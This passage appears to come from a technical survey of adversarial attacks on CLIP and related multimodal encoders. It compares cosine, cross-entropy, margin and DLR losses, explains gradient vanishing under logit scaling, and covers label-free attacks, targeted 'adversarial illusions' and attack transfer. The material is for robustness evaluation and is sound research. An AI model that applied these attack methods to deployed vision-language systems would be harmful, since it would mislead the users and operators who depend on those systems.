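Takahashi and colleagues argue that within a single layer it can do the reverse. If φ is the angle between the gradients of the two maps with respect to the perturbation, and ρ is the size of the second gradient divided by that of the first, then

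‖∇A‖² = ‖∇A_1‖² (1 + λ²ρ² − 2λρ cos φ)

With λ = 0.8 and gradients of equal size, the combined gradient is 0.2 times the size of the first map's gradient if the two point in the same direction, and 1.8 times its size if they point in opposite directions. Because the subtraction sharpens the model's focus only where the maps disagree, Takahashi and colleagues expect training to favour opposed gradients, which would make the model more sensitive to small changes in the image.

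To test this on CLIP, they took DiffCLIP, a version with differential attention that its developers had trained on CC12M, a collection of captioned web images. They attacked CLIP and DiffCLIP by minimising the cosine similarity between each image and a text such as "a photo of a dog". The images came from the validation sets of COCO (about 40,000 images, 80 categories) and ImageNet (50,000 images, 1,000 classes). Some attacks spread a small perturbation over the whole image, while others could set the pixels freely inside a small square at a random position. (For comparison, the group also trained image classifiers without a text encoder. There is no text to move away from in those models, so the attack on them used cross-entropy.)

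On COCO, DiffCLIP was more vulnerable than CLIP at every budget and every patch size. On ImageNet, it was only slightly more vulnerable to small perturbations, and the two models were about equally vulnerable to patch attacks. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that the scale and diversity of a data set affect how visible the weakness is. When they repeated PGD with three random starts per image, the attack success rates rose, and DiffCLIP's was still at least as high as CLIP's at every budget.

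Their success rate counts every image whose predicted label changes, including images that the model had mislabelled before the attack, so subtracting it from 100% doesn't give robust accuracy. A higher rate could mean that DiffCLIP's embeddings move further for the same perturbation, or that its correct labels had smaller leads to begin with. A separate measurement favours the first explanation, because adding random noise of up to 8/255 to the images changed the outputs of the attention layers more in DiffCLIP than in CLIP. Opposed gradients also occurred in DiffCLIP, most often in the first layer.

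### A lower similarity is not yet a wrong label

CLIP chooses the label with the highest score, but the cosine objective includes only the correct class's score. A perturbation can therefore lower that score without changing the label. The table illustrates this with two possible perturbations of the dog photograph.

| | Clean image | Larger fall | Smaller fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to "dog" (correct) | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
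| Similarity to "cat" | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Similarity to "car" | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Squared distance from "dog" | 1.40 | 1.56 | 1.44 |
| Probability of "dog" | 0.993 | 0.98 | 0.27 |
| Label | dog | dog | cat |

One of the two perturbations lowers the image's cosine similarity to "dog" four times as much as the other, but it doesn't change the label. The similarity to "cat" falls almost as much, so CLIP still gives "dog" a probability of 0.98. The other perturbation lowers the similarity to "dog" by only 0.02 but changes the label because it also raises the similarity to "cat". The cosine loss ranks the failed perturbation above the successful one, so an attacker who kept only the image with the lowest similarity to "dog" would discard the adversarial example. This is another reason to check the label during the run.

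The rival classes' scores fall because the class texts have similar embeddings. The texts share a template, and their embeddings all lie in the text region of the embedding space. Each text embedding is the average of all the class embeddings plus a remainder specific to that class. The average adds the same amount to every class's score, so it does not affect the predicted label. But the cosine objective pushes the image embedding away from both the average and the remainder, and if the texts are very similar, the average makes up most of the text embedding.

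The size of this effect depends on how similar the texts are. Suppose "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" have a cosine similarity of 0.87, and the attacker could rotate the image embedding directly away from the "dog" text. A rotation of 4.7 degrees would lower the image's similarity to 0.22 for "dog" and 0.18 for "cat", as in the table. The two similarities would become equal only after 22.5 degrees, when both had fallen to about −0.09. Rotating the embedding straight towards the boundary between the two texts would make them equal after 5.6 degrees.

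A real attack changes pixels and can't choose the rotation freely, so these angles are only an illustration, but they show that the detour matters when the encoder limits how far the embedding can turn. Ordinary CLIP lets the embedding move so far that the attack reaches a wrong label anyway, which explains the 0.0% that Nie and colleagues report. If a more robust encoder limited the turn to ten degrees, the cosine attack in this example would fail, and the evaluator would record the image as robust even though a turn within that limit, in another direction, would have reached a wrong label.

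A longer list of classes reduces how far the image embedding must move from the correct text before the image is misclassified. As the embedding moves away, a rival class's score falls less if its text is less similar to the correct one. Among a thousand classes, there is more likely to be a rival whose score starts just below the correct class's and falls only a little.

The distinction also affects what counts as a successful attack. When Zhang and colleagues minimised the cosine similarity for images from six animal classes of ImageNet, every image became less similar to its text, which they counted as success against the similarity measure. This is a much weaker condition than a changed label, and any competent optimiser should meet it.

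### Cosine in the text, cross-entropy in the code

Papers on CLIP often speak of minimising cosine similarity when the attack actually maximises cross-entropy computed from cosine similarities. The two losses differ by a single line:

```
L = -s[y]                          # cosine objective
L = -log(softmax(100 * s)[y])      # cross-entropy over all K classes
```

Both lines use cosine similarities, which probably explains the loose wording. Only the second, cross-entropy, uses the wrong classes. It needs them because a softmax over the correct text alone always gives a probability of 1, so the loss would be zero for every image. A formula that includes only the image and its correct text therefore cannot be cross-entropy. Nie and colleagues give such a formula in their general description of attacks on CLIP, but say that the loss is typically cross-entropy. Their appendix is clearer and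 gives the cosine attack its own formula.

It is less clear which loss SAFT's attack maximises. Zhang and colleagues define it as cosine dissimilarity and give the averaged formula quoted above. In their introduction, however, they say that adversarial examples are typically generated by maximising cross-entropy, with CLIP's class probabilities derived from cosine similarities. For the experiments, they adopt the loss of TGA-ZSR, an earlier fine-tuning method that combines cross-entropy over the class texts with terms for the model's attention. The README for their code gives training commands for both methods but doesn't name the loss that the attack maximises. For reproducing the attack, the attack code would be a more reliable source than the term "cosine dissimilarity".

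Cross-entropy is a good choice for the training half of such a method, whatever the attack maximises, because it compares the correct text with the others. If training only maximised cosine similarity with the correct text, an encoder could score fairly high by mapping all images to the average of the class text embeddings, and it would then be unable to tell any classes apart. The attack does not carry this risk because it does not change the encoder's weights.

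A cosine attack needs only the image's similarity to the correct text, so the inputs to the loss function can show whether an attack's code uses this objective. In *CLIP-Test-time-Counterattacks*, the code for a test-time defence called TTC, Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) pass the scores of all the classes and the index of the correct one to the loss in their main PGD attack. This is the usual form for cross-entropy, and their summary of the method likewise describes perturbations that maximise the classification loss.

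Another function in the same file compares the attacked image with the original. Its comment describes the aim as maximising their cosine similarity, but the code lowers the similarity by taking steps that increase one minus its value.

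## Cross-entropy and margin losses, which also use the wrong classes

The cosine objective can take a detour because it ignores the wrong classes. Cross-entropy brings them in through the softmax. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that CLIP gives to the correct class:

CE = −log p_y = −λ s_y + log Σ_j exp(λ s_j)

The attacker raises this loss, which lowers the correct class's probability p_y and raises the total probability of the wrong classes by the same amount. The image affects the loss only through its cosine similarities to the class texts, so the gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of those similarities. The weights explain most of what the attack does.

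### A weighted sum of cosine gradients

The first part of the loss has the gradient −λ∇s_y. The second part, the logarithm of the sum, has the gradient λ Σ_k p_k ∇s_k, because exp(λ s_k) divided by the sum of all such terms is p_k. Adding the two gives

∇CE = λ Σ_k ( p_k − 1[k = y] ) ∇s_k

where 1[k = y] is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. The correct class has the weight −λ(1 − p_y), so its term is the cosine objective multiplied by a positive number. Each wrong class has the weight +λp_k and pulls the image towards its own text, more strongly the more probable it already is. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) derives the same kind of sum for ordinary classifiers, where a learned vector for each class takes the place of the text embedding.

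The weights add up to zero because the probabilities add up to one, so the average that all the text embeddings share cancels and only the differences between classes affect the direction of the step. Suppose "dog" and "cat" are the only classes and their texts have a cosine similarity of 0.87, as before. Cross-entropy then turns the image embedding straight towards the boundary between them and reaches it after 5.6 degrees, compared with 22.5 degrees for the cosine objective.

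### What the logit scale changes

For the dog photograph, with similarities of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20, the weights on the three cosine gradients depend on λ as follows.

| Logit scale λ | "dog" (correct) | "cat" | "car" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.65 | +0.33 | +0.32 |
| 14.3 | −6.0 | +4.0 | +2.0 |
| 100 | −0.67 | +0.67 | +0.005 |

An l_inf attack depends only on the proportions within a row, not on the row's overall size. At scale 100 the attack pulls the image away from "dog" and towards "cat", and "car" hardly matters. At scale 1 it pulls towards "cat" and "car" almost equally, although "car" is twice as far from overtaking "dog". The middle row corresponds to a temperature of 0.07, which Lu and colleagues use for fine-tuning.

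At a low scale, the loss can be higher for a perturbation that fails than for one that succeeds. For example, one perturbation of a dog image might give similarities of 0.26 for "dog", 0.25 for "cat" and 0.25 for a third class, so the predicted label is still "dog". Another might give 0.28, 0.29 and 0.20, which changes the label to "cat". At scale 1 the loss is 1.092 for the first and 1.076 for the second, so an attack that maximizes the loss would choose the first, which fails. At scale 100 the losses are 0.55 and 1.31, so it would choose the second.

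With many classes, even scale 100 does not single out the nearest wrong class. Suppose that among the thousand classes of ImageNet, one wrong class has a similarity 0.05 below that of the correct class, and the other 998 are all 0.10 below. Relative to the correct class, the nearest wrong class has a probability of e^−5, or 0.0067, and each of the others has e^−10. Together, the 998 others come to 0.045, almost seven times as much as the nearest one, so the attack pulls mostly towards their average. At scale 1 this happens with any realistic set of similarities. Each wrong class then has a weight of about 0.001, and the attack comes close to the cosine objective with the average text removed.

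Published formulas differ on whether they include the scale λ. Nie and colleagues and Lu and colleagues include it. Schlarmann and colleagues write TeCoA's loss as a softmax over the bare cosine similarities, and so does *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trains CLIP to resist attacks on broad categories such as "mammal" as well as narrow ones such as "cat". Taken literally, the formulas without a scale mean λ = 1. The code may still multiply the similarities by 100, as OpenAI's model does, so anyone repeating an attack has to look up the scale in the code.

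### When the gradient becomes too small

The weight on the correct class contains the factor 1 − p_y, which is tiny when CLIP gives that class a probability near 1. With one rival and a scale of 100, this factor shrinks by a factor of about 150 for every 0.05 that the correct class gains in cosine similarity. The last column of the table uses an assumed rate of 0.0001 for how fast the difference between the two similarities changes with a pixel value, which is the average used earlier for a single similarity.

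| Lead of the correct class | Weight on the correct class | Derivative of the loss for one pixel value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.67 | 0.00007 |
| 0.10 | −0.0045 | 0.0000005 |
| 0.15 | −0.00003 | 0.000000003 |
| 0.20 | −0.0000002 | 0.00000000002 |

At a lead of about 0.12 or more, the typical derivative rounds to zero in half precision, so most pixels do not change. Single precision can represent all the derivatives in the table, but its numbers near 1 are so widely spaced that p_y rounds to exactly 1 once the lead reaches about 0.17. An implementation that computes p_y − 1 directly then gets zero for the correct class, leaving only the small terms that push the image towards the wrong classes. Lowering λ inside the softmax can fix this, but multiplying the finished loss by a constant cannot, because the zeros stay zero.

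Most leads in ordinary CLIP are well below 0.17, so the problem should be uncommon at single precision. It cannot arise at scale 1, because the factor 1 − p_y is still 0.12 even with the largest possible lead, 2, and only one wrong class.

Ordinary classifiers have no such limit, because their logits can grow without bound. Croce and Hein ran 100 steps of PGD on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 81.30% accuracy on clean images, dividing its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. With the original logits, nearly every derivative was exactly zero and the attack had almost no effect. Dividing the logits by a constant made the attack work, even though it doesn't change any predicted label. Without the division, the classifier's robust accuracy was 79.67% against APGD with cross-entropy and 41.16% against APGD with another loss.

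Sometimes the scale is too low and has to be raised instead. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) multiplies the logits by 10 while computing the perturbation, which gets past a defence that had looked robust to ordinary PGD. In the dog example, the weight on the correct class is largest in magnitude at a scale of about 23, where it is −6.8, ten times its size at either 1 or 100.

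In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) recompute the best scale from the current logits before every step. An earlier loss, MIFPE, divides the logits by the gap between the two highest. For the dog photograph, that gap is 0.05, so the scale is 20. On one of the most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers, 100 steps with plain cross-entropy left 67.96% robust accuracy, compared with 65.96% for MIFPE and 65.95% for the best scale. AutoAttack needed at least 4,900 steps to reach 65.87%.

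Nearly all of the gain comes from dividing by the gap, and the exact optimum adds very little. Yu and colleagues attribute the gain to smaller rounding errors. But the division also changes how much weight the attack gives each wrong class, and their comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

The gradient grows again as soon as the attack makes progress. When "cat" leads "dog" by 0.01, the weight on "dog" is already −73, and it approaches −100 as the image moves further into the wrong class. An attack that continues after its first success therefore produces confident mistakes. Lu and colleagues found that CLIP can be less uncertain about attacked CIFAR-10 images than about clean ones, at a budget of only 1/255.

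### The Carlini–Wagner margin loss

A more direct remedy is to leave out the softmax. The margin loss, which Carlini and Wagner introduced, is the highest wrong score minus the correct one:

M = max_{k≠y} s_k − s_y

The margin loss is positive exactly when CLIP's label is wrong. For the dog photograph it is −0.05, and its gradient is ∇s_cat − ∇s_dog. The weights are therefore −1 for dog, +1 for cat and 0 for the other class, however confident CLIP is. Papers usually define the loss on the logits, which multiplies it by λ. This makes no difference with sign steps unless the scale is so extreme that the numbers overflow or underflow.

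For correctly classified images, the gradient of cross-entropy at a high scale λ points in nearly the same direction as the gradient of the margin loss M, as long as there are few classes. As λ grows, CE/λ approaches max(0, M). This limit is constant at zero wherever the image is classified correctly, so the cross-entropy gradient fades there.

*Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) measured how much using the softmax in the objective weakens an attack. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which uses the logits, succeeded on 100% of images for two small CIFAR-10 classifiers. When the objective used softmax outputs or cross-entropy instead, success dropped to 88.62% for one classifier and 93.41% for the other. The second had been trained with weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small and so tends to keep its logits small.

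The name "Carlini–Wagner" also stands for a whole attack, which differs from PGD in more than its loss. It has no fixed budget and searches for the smallest perturbation that works. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the version for a chosen wrong class t, with z for the logits:

minimise ‖x' − x‖₂² + c · max(0, max_{i≠t} z_i − z_t) over x' ∈ [0, 1]^d

The constant c sets the balance between a small perturbation and a wrong label. Once class t leads, the second term is zero and the attack only shrinks the perturbation, so it stops at images that barely cross the boundary. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes replacing the 0 with −κ, where κ sets a minimum lead. With CLIP's logits, κ = 5 means class t must lead by 0.05 in cosine similarity. Papers on CLIP often report a "C&W" result at a stated ε, which usually comes from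 PGD with the margin loss and not from this minimisation.

The margin loss also has a weakness, because it considers only the wrong class with the highest score at each step. If that class is "cat" in one step and "car" in the next, the attack changes direction and may undo some of its earlier progress. The wrong class with the highest score at the start is also not always the one that the image can reach within the budget.

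### The DLR loss

Croce and Hein wanted a loss that depends on as little as the label does. Adding a constant to all logits, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves the label as it is. Their difference of logits ratio (DLR) has the same property:

DLR = −( z_y − max_{k≠y} z_k ) / ( z_π1 − z_π3 )

Here z_π1 is the highest logit and z_π3 the third highest, whichever classes they belong to. Adding a constant to every logit changes neither difference. In CLIP every logit is λs_k, so λ cancels between the numerator and the denominator. The DLR attack is therefore the same in papers that use different logit scales or none.

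In the notation of the PGD pseudocode, with s holding the K similarities, the two losses are

```
m = max of s over all classes except y
a = s sorted from highest to lowest
L = m - s[y]                        # margin loss
L = (m - s[y]) / (a[0] - a[2])      # DLR
```

The two perturbations of the dog photograph that the cosine objective ranks in the wrong order show how the losses differ. One lowers the similarities to 0.22, 0.18 and 0.14 but leaves the label unchanged, while the other gives 0.28, 0.29 and 0.20 and changes it.

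| Loss | Clean image | Failed perturbation | Successful perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, −s_y | −0.30 | −0.22 | −0.28 |
| Cross-entropy, λ = 1 | 1.049 | 1.059 | 1.076 |
| Cross-entropy, λ = 100 | 0.007 | 0.018 | 1.31 |
| Margin | −0.05 | −0.04 | +0.01 |
| DLR | −0.50 | −0.50 | +0.11 |

Only the cosine loss ranks the failed perturbation first. The perturbation leaves the DLR loss unchanged because it shrinks all the gaps between the classes in the same proportion.

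The denominator also changes the direction of the attack. Differentiating the ratio at the clean image gives weights of −5 on "dog", +10 on "cat" and −5 on "car". DLR therefore moves the image towards the nearest rival class, and away from the third class as strongly as from the correct one. Croce and Hein describe this as a bias towards changing the decision, meaning that the loss favours images for which the top two classes score nearly the same and the third scores lower.

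To steer the image towards a chosen class t, they use

Targeted DLR = −( z_y − z_t ) / ( z_π1 − (z_π3 + z_π4)/2 )

The fourth logit keeps the gradient from being zero when the correct class has the highest logit and t has the third highest. With the old denominator, the numerator and denominator would then be equal, so the loss would always be −1. Croce and Hein run this attack once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the clean image. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet classifiers, it beat the untargeted version with five random restarts in 35 of 36 cases.

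### Two classes are too few

The untargeted DLR loss needs at least three classes, and the targeted version needs at least four. PCAM, one of the usual CLIP test sets, contains small microscope images of lymph-node tissue and has only two classes, tumour and no tumour. Schlarmann and colleagues therefore attacked it with cross-entropy alone, whereas they used both cross-entropy and targeted DLR on their other data sets. Zhang and colleagues also report an AutoAttack result for PCAM, which cannot have used either DLR loss in its usual form.

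The omission probably matters little. With two classes, cross-entropy reduces to log(1 + exp(λM)), which rises whenever the margin loss M rises. Their gradients have the same signs and they rank all images in the same order, so PGD and APGD take the same steps with either loss, apart from rounding. A targeted attack also adds nothing, because there is only one wrong class.

A bigger problem with PCAM is that the encoders often perform no better than chance. Schlarmann and colleagues' CLIP encoder, fine-tuned at 4/255 with their method, FARE, scores 50.0% on clean images and 50.2% under attack at both of their budgets. An encoder that gives nearly every image the same label would produce such figures, and its "robust accuracy" would not measure robustness.

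### Which loss is strongest?

Croce and Hein compared the three losses on the 43 classifiers trained against l_inf attacks that they had used to test APGD's step rule. Average robust accuracy under APGD was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with untargeted DLR. On individual models, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better, so they consider DLR the safer choice. For classifiers trained against l_2 attacks, the three losses gave similar results.

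But the order changes with the models. Yu and colleagues compared the cross-entropy, margin and DLR losses by running 100 steps of PGD on fifteen CIFAR-10 classifiers at 8/255. The margin loss was the strongest on twelve of them and cross-entropy on the other three. Cross-entropy was also the strongest on all five of their MNIST classifiers, and it beat DLR in all nine tests that Croce and Hein ran on defences in which the classifier makes random choices as it runs.

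Zhang and colleagues tested four fine-tuned CLIP image encoders against three attacks. All four are ViT-B/32 models fine-tuned on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Two are TeCoA and TGA-ZSR. The other two are PMG-AFT, which keeps the encoder's outputs close to those of the original CLIP, and SAFT-L, the version of SAFT whose class descriptions come from a text-only language model. The figures are robust accuracies at a budget of 1/255, averaged over 15 data sets not used for fine-tuning.

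| Encoder | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 26.00 | 23.64 | 23.93 |
| PMG-AFT | 27.54 | 26.69 | 25.83 |
| TGA-ZSR | 31.50 | 28.89 | 29.94 |
| SAFT-L | 35.35 | 30.06 | 37.45 |

AutoAttack is the strongest attack on three of the encoders, and Carlini–Wagner is the strongest on PMG-AFT. Against SAFT-L, Carlini–Wagner is the weakest of the three attacks and leaves accuracy 7.4 points higher than AutoAttack does. The four encoders rank in the same order under every attack, but the gaps between them vary. SAFT-L leads TGA-ZSR by 7.5 points under Carlini–Wagner, 3.9 under PGD and 1.2 under AutoAttack. A paper that reported only one attack could therefore present the same improvement as large or marginal, depending on which attack it chose.

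The columns probably differ in more than the loss. AutoAttack is a set of four attacks: APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with DLR, FAB and Square Attack. FAB looks for the smallest successful perturbation. It works with differences between logits, and *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) proves that rescaling the logits does not change its result. Square Attack tries random changes and uses no gradient. (In the version that Croce and Hein published, the DLR and FAB attacks are targeted. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022) calls that version "Targeted AutoAttack" and keeps the plain name for the untargeted one.)

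AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail, so accuracy under AutoAttack should rarely be higher than under plain PGD with cross-entropy. But PMG-AFT's accuracy on ImageNet is 19.17% under AutoAttack and 15.02% under PGD, and its accuracy on photographs of cars is 9.59% under AutoAttack and 5.54% under PGD. Gaps this large suggest that the runs used different images, settings or components. The table is still good evidence that an encoder's score depends on the attack, but it is weaker evidence about which loss is responsible.

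Nobody knows in advance which loss will work best on a new encoder, so it makes sense to run several attacks and count an image as robust only if all of them fail on it. Two attacks with similar averages may succeed on different images. On one of Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 classifiers, the best single attack reduced robust accuracy to 29.10% and APGD with targeted DLR reduced it to 29.73%, but only 26.93% of the images were still classified correctly under all four attacks.

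## Attacks without labels and attacks towards a chosen text

The cosine objective needs the correct text, and cross-entropy and the margin loss need the wrong ones as well. An attacker can do without any text by pushing the image embedding away from its own original position:

minimise cos( f(x + δ), f(x) ) over all δ with ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d

This label-free attack requires only an image and the image encoder, so it suits an attacker who doesn't know what the image will be used for. It also suits tasks in which no single text describes the whole image. Nie and colleagues used it against a CLIP-based segmentation system, which labels each region of a picture. With a budget of 4/255, the overlap between the predicted and true regions fell from 37.7% to 20.8%.

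FARE, the fine-tuning method of Schlarmann and colleagues, uses a squared distance instead of a cosine. In each training step, PGD looks for the perturbation that solves

maximise ‖ f(x + δ) − f_orig(x) ‖²

where f is the encoder in training and f_orig is the original CLIP encoder. The weights of f then change so as to shrink this distance. The embeddings keep their raw lengths because FARE is also meant to protect assistants such as LLaVA, which use them unscaled. The exact measure of distance matters little. When Schlarmann and colleagues replaced the squared distance with the sum of absolute differences, average robust accuracy at 2/255 went from 33.7% to 33.9%.

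### No gradient at the clean image

At δ = 0, the perturbed embedding and the original one are the same vector. Their cosine similarity is 1, the highest possible value, and their squared distance is 0, the lowest. A smooth function has a gradient of zero at such a point, and the formulas confirm it. The gradient of the cosine with respect to the raw embedding z is

( u_0 − s u ) / ‖z‖

where u_0 is the original embedding scaled to length one, u is the current one, and s is their cosine similarity. At the start u equals u_0 and s equals 1, so the numerator is zero. For the squared distance, the gradient with respect to the pixels is

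2 Jᵀ ( f(x + δ) − f(x) )

where J contains the derivative of every embedding entry with respect to every pixel value. The bracket is zero at the start, whatever J is.

If a label-free PGD attack starts at the clean image, it never moves away from that image, and an evaluator would report the clean accuracy as robust accuracy. A text anchor avoids this problem because the image embedding starts more than 70 degrees away from the text embedding.

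Starting from random noise within the budget avoids the zero gradient at δ = 0. After a small perturbation δ, the embedding has moved by roughly Jδ, so the gradient of the squared distance is about 2JᵀJδ. Repeated multiplication by JᵀJ, known as power iteration, finds the direction that J stretches most. The first few steps of a label-free attack do something similar, turning random noise into the pixel patterns that move the embedding furthest. If the noise turns the embedding by one degree, the derivatives are initially about 54 times smaller than when the loss compares the image with a text at 72.5 degrees. A sign step uses only the signs of the derivatives, so their size doesn't matter unless they are rounded to zero.

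In this approximation, δ and −δ raise the loss equally, but they push the embedding in opposite directions, and one may produce a wrong label when the other doesn't. Several random starts are therefore more useful here than with a text anchor, provided that the attacker checks the label after each one.

Code without a random start may still work by accident, because rounding errors in the cosine can leave tiny derivatives that should have been zero, and the sign step turns them into full-sized moves in arbitrary directions. FARE's attack doesn't depend on rounding errors to leave the clean image. Once training has changed the weights, f(x) differs from f_orig(x), so the gradient at the clean image is no longer zero.

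Two test-time defences try to push a suspicious image's embedding away from its current position, but the distance from that position gives no usable gradient at the first step. BaP, described in *Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), therefore starts the correction from random noise of up to 4/255. CSR, by Nie and colleagues, starts from the image as received, but its loss also pulls the embedding towards that of a blurred copy, and this term supplies the first gradient.

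### How a shift in the embedding affects the label

A label-free attack maximises movement, and movement alone doesn't decide the label. Schlarmann and colleagues proved an inequality that connects the two. They state it for the outputs of the original and the fine-tuned encoder on one image, but the proof works for any two image embeddings v and w and any text embedding t:

| cos(v, t) − cos(w, t) | ≤ 2 ‖v − w‖ / max( ‖v‖, ‖w‖ )

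The cosine similarity to any text changes by at most twice the size of the shift divided by the embedding's length. The proof takes three steps, with the text embedding t scaled to length one.

1. The left side is the size of the dot product of t with v/‖v‖ − w/‖w‖. Because t has length one, this is at most ‖ v/‖v‖ − w/‖w‖ ‖.
2. Adding and subtracting w/‖v‖ splits that vector into (v − w)/‖v‖ and w(1/‖v‖ − 1/‖w‖). The first part has length ‖v − w‖/‖v‖ and the second has length | ‖w‖ − ‖v‖ | / ‖v‖.
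3. The lengths of two vectors never differ by more than the distance between them, so the second part is no longer than the first. The total is at most 2‖v − w‖/‖v‖. Swapping v and w gives the same bound with ‖w‖, and the smaller of the two bounds is the one above.

The right side doesn't contain t, so the bound holds for any text, including class names chosen after training. If no allowed perturbation can shift an embedding by more than 1% of its length, no cosine similarity can change by more than 0.02. FARE can therefore train without a list of classes and still protect zero-shot classification.

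For the dog photograph, "dog" leads "cat" by 0.05. In the worst case, the similarity to "dog" falls by the full bound and the similarity to "cat" rises by it, so the label is certain not to change if the shift is below 1.25% of the embedding's length. This limit is very cautious. If the two texts have a cosine similarity of 0.87, as in the earlier example, the smallest shift that reaches the boundary is 9.8%, which turns the embedding by 5.6 degrees. The limit is lower because the inequality allows for a harmful change in length and for the two scores moving in opposite directions by the full amount, which scores for such similar texts can't do.

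A large shift in the embedding does not guarantee any change in the similarities. Doubling an embedding's length shifts it by 100% but changes no cosine similarity. Rotating the embedding can also leave the similarities unchanged. In the same example, the part of the image embedding that lies in the plane of the "dog" and "cat" texts has a length of only 0.30. The rest has a length of 0.95 and is perpendicular to both texts, so it adds nothing to either score. Reversing that perpendicular part would turn the embedding by 145 degrees and leave the similarities at exactly 0.30 and 0.25. A real perturbation is unlikely to do this, but it would count as a near-perfect attack under the label-free loss. A longer list of classes restricts such movements, because more directions then affect at least one score.

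### Towards a chosen text or image

Some attackers want one particular answer. They choose a target embedding a, which may come from a text or from another image, and solve

maximise cos( f(x + δ), a ) over the same set of perturbations

The gradient is the same as for the cosine objective, except that the target text a replaces the correct text and the sign is reversed. An unrelated target usually starts at an angle of more than 80 degrees, where the gradient is close to its maximum, so the attack can start from the clean image.

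In classification, the attacker can also raise the target's softmax probability. If the target for the dog photograph is "car" and the logit scale is 100, the attack pulls the embedding towards "car" with a weight of 100 and pushes it away from "dog" with a weight of 99.3 and from "cat" with a weight of 0.7. Raising only the cosine similarity with "car" pulls the embedding towards "car" without pushing it away from the other classes. Because class texts resemble one another, moving towards "a photo of a car" tends to raise the other classes' scores too, and the image is classified as a car only if the score for "car" rises faster than theirs.

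A targeted attack succeeds only if CLIP predicts the text the attacker chose. If the attacker aims for "car" and CLIP wrongly predicts "cat", the attack has failed, but the image still counts as misclassified when robust accuracy is measured. A targeted attack can therefore have a low success rate and still greatly reduce robust accuracy.

### Adversarial illusions

In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) measured how close an attacker can bring an image to a chosen text. They tested ImageBind, which places images, sounds and other inputs in CLIP's embedding space, and AudioCLIP, which extends a different version of CLIP to sound. For each of 100 ImageNet images, they drew a target label at random, put it in the usual template and minimised one minus the cosine similarity between the image and text embeddings, with 7,500 iterations of PGD.

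| Image and text | ImageBind: similarity | ImageBind: classified as that text | AudioCLIP: similarity | AudioCLIP: classified as that text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image, correct text | 0.288 | 67% | 0.145 | 27% |
| Clean image, target text | 0.089 | 0% | 0.067 | 1% |
| Attacked at 1/255, target text | 0.574 | 93% | 0.356 | 90% |
| Attacked at 4/255, target text | 0.868 | 100% | 0.651 | 100% |
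| Attacked at 16/255, target text | 0.955 | 100% | 0.784 | 100% |

At the smallest budget, an altered picture matches a random text about twice as well as real pictures match their own labels. In ImageBind, the average angle to the target shrinks from about 85 degrees to 55, so the image embedding turns by at least about 30 degrees. At a budget of 16/255, the angle is 17 degrees. The modality gap, which keeps ordinary images far from all texts, is evidently a property of natural images rather than a limit on what the encoder can produce.

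Classification requires a much looser match, so a targeted attack on an embedding can succeed for classification and fail for another application. In a separate experiment, Zhang, Jha and colleagues changed the images by trial and error, without gradients, and stopped once the label changed. An average similarity of 0.26 was enough for ImageBind to assign the target label to 98% of the images. But when they passed those embeddings to an image generator, the output hardly ever showed the target. The target appeared 38% of the time at a similarity of 0.37, and 64% of the time with the gradient-based attack at 16/255.

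The group also tested transfer, in which the attacker computes the perturbation on one model and uses it on another. Perturbations made on an OpenCLIP vision transformer fooled ImageBind every time and AudioCLIP 1% of the time. Those made on an OpenCLIP ResNet, an older kind of network, never fooled ImageBind but fooled AudioCLIP 88% of the time. ImageBind builds on a transformer and AudioCLIP on a ResNet, so the perturbations transferred well only between models of the same family. When each perturbation was optimised on both OpenCLIP models, the success rate was 100% on ImageBind and 90% on AudioCLIP. The AudioCLIP results come from a partly trained version, and the perturbations did not transfer to the fully trained one.

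### A text or an image as the target

Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, compared the two kinds of target. They paired each of 50,000 ImageNet pictures with a random COCO caption. One attack moved the picture's embedding towards the caption's embedding. The other used Stable Diffusion to generate an image from the caption, then moved the picture's embedding towards the generated image's embedding. Both attacks ran 100 steps of PGD with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

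On the encoder under attack, a text target gave much higher similarity to the caption than an image target did. For a CLIP vision transformer, the clean pictures had an average similarity of 0.142 to their assigned captions. The text target raised it to 0.570 and the image target to 0.302. The generated drawings scored 0.313, so the attack with an image target came close to the highest similarity that could be expected of it.

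The order reversed on models that the attackers could not differentiate. Zhao and colleagues asked six image-reading models what each picture showed and measured the similarity between the answer and the target caption. (Both are texts, so even unrelated pairs score around 0.4.)

| Model | Clean image | Text target | Image target |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.483 | 0.755 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 |
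| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.483 | 0.543 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.470 | 0.476 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 |

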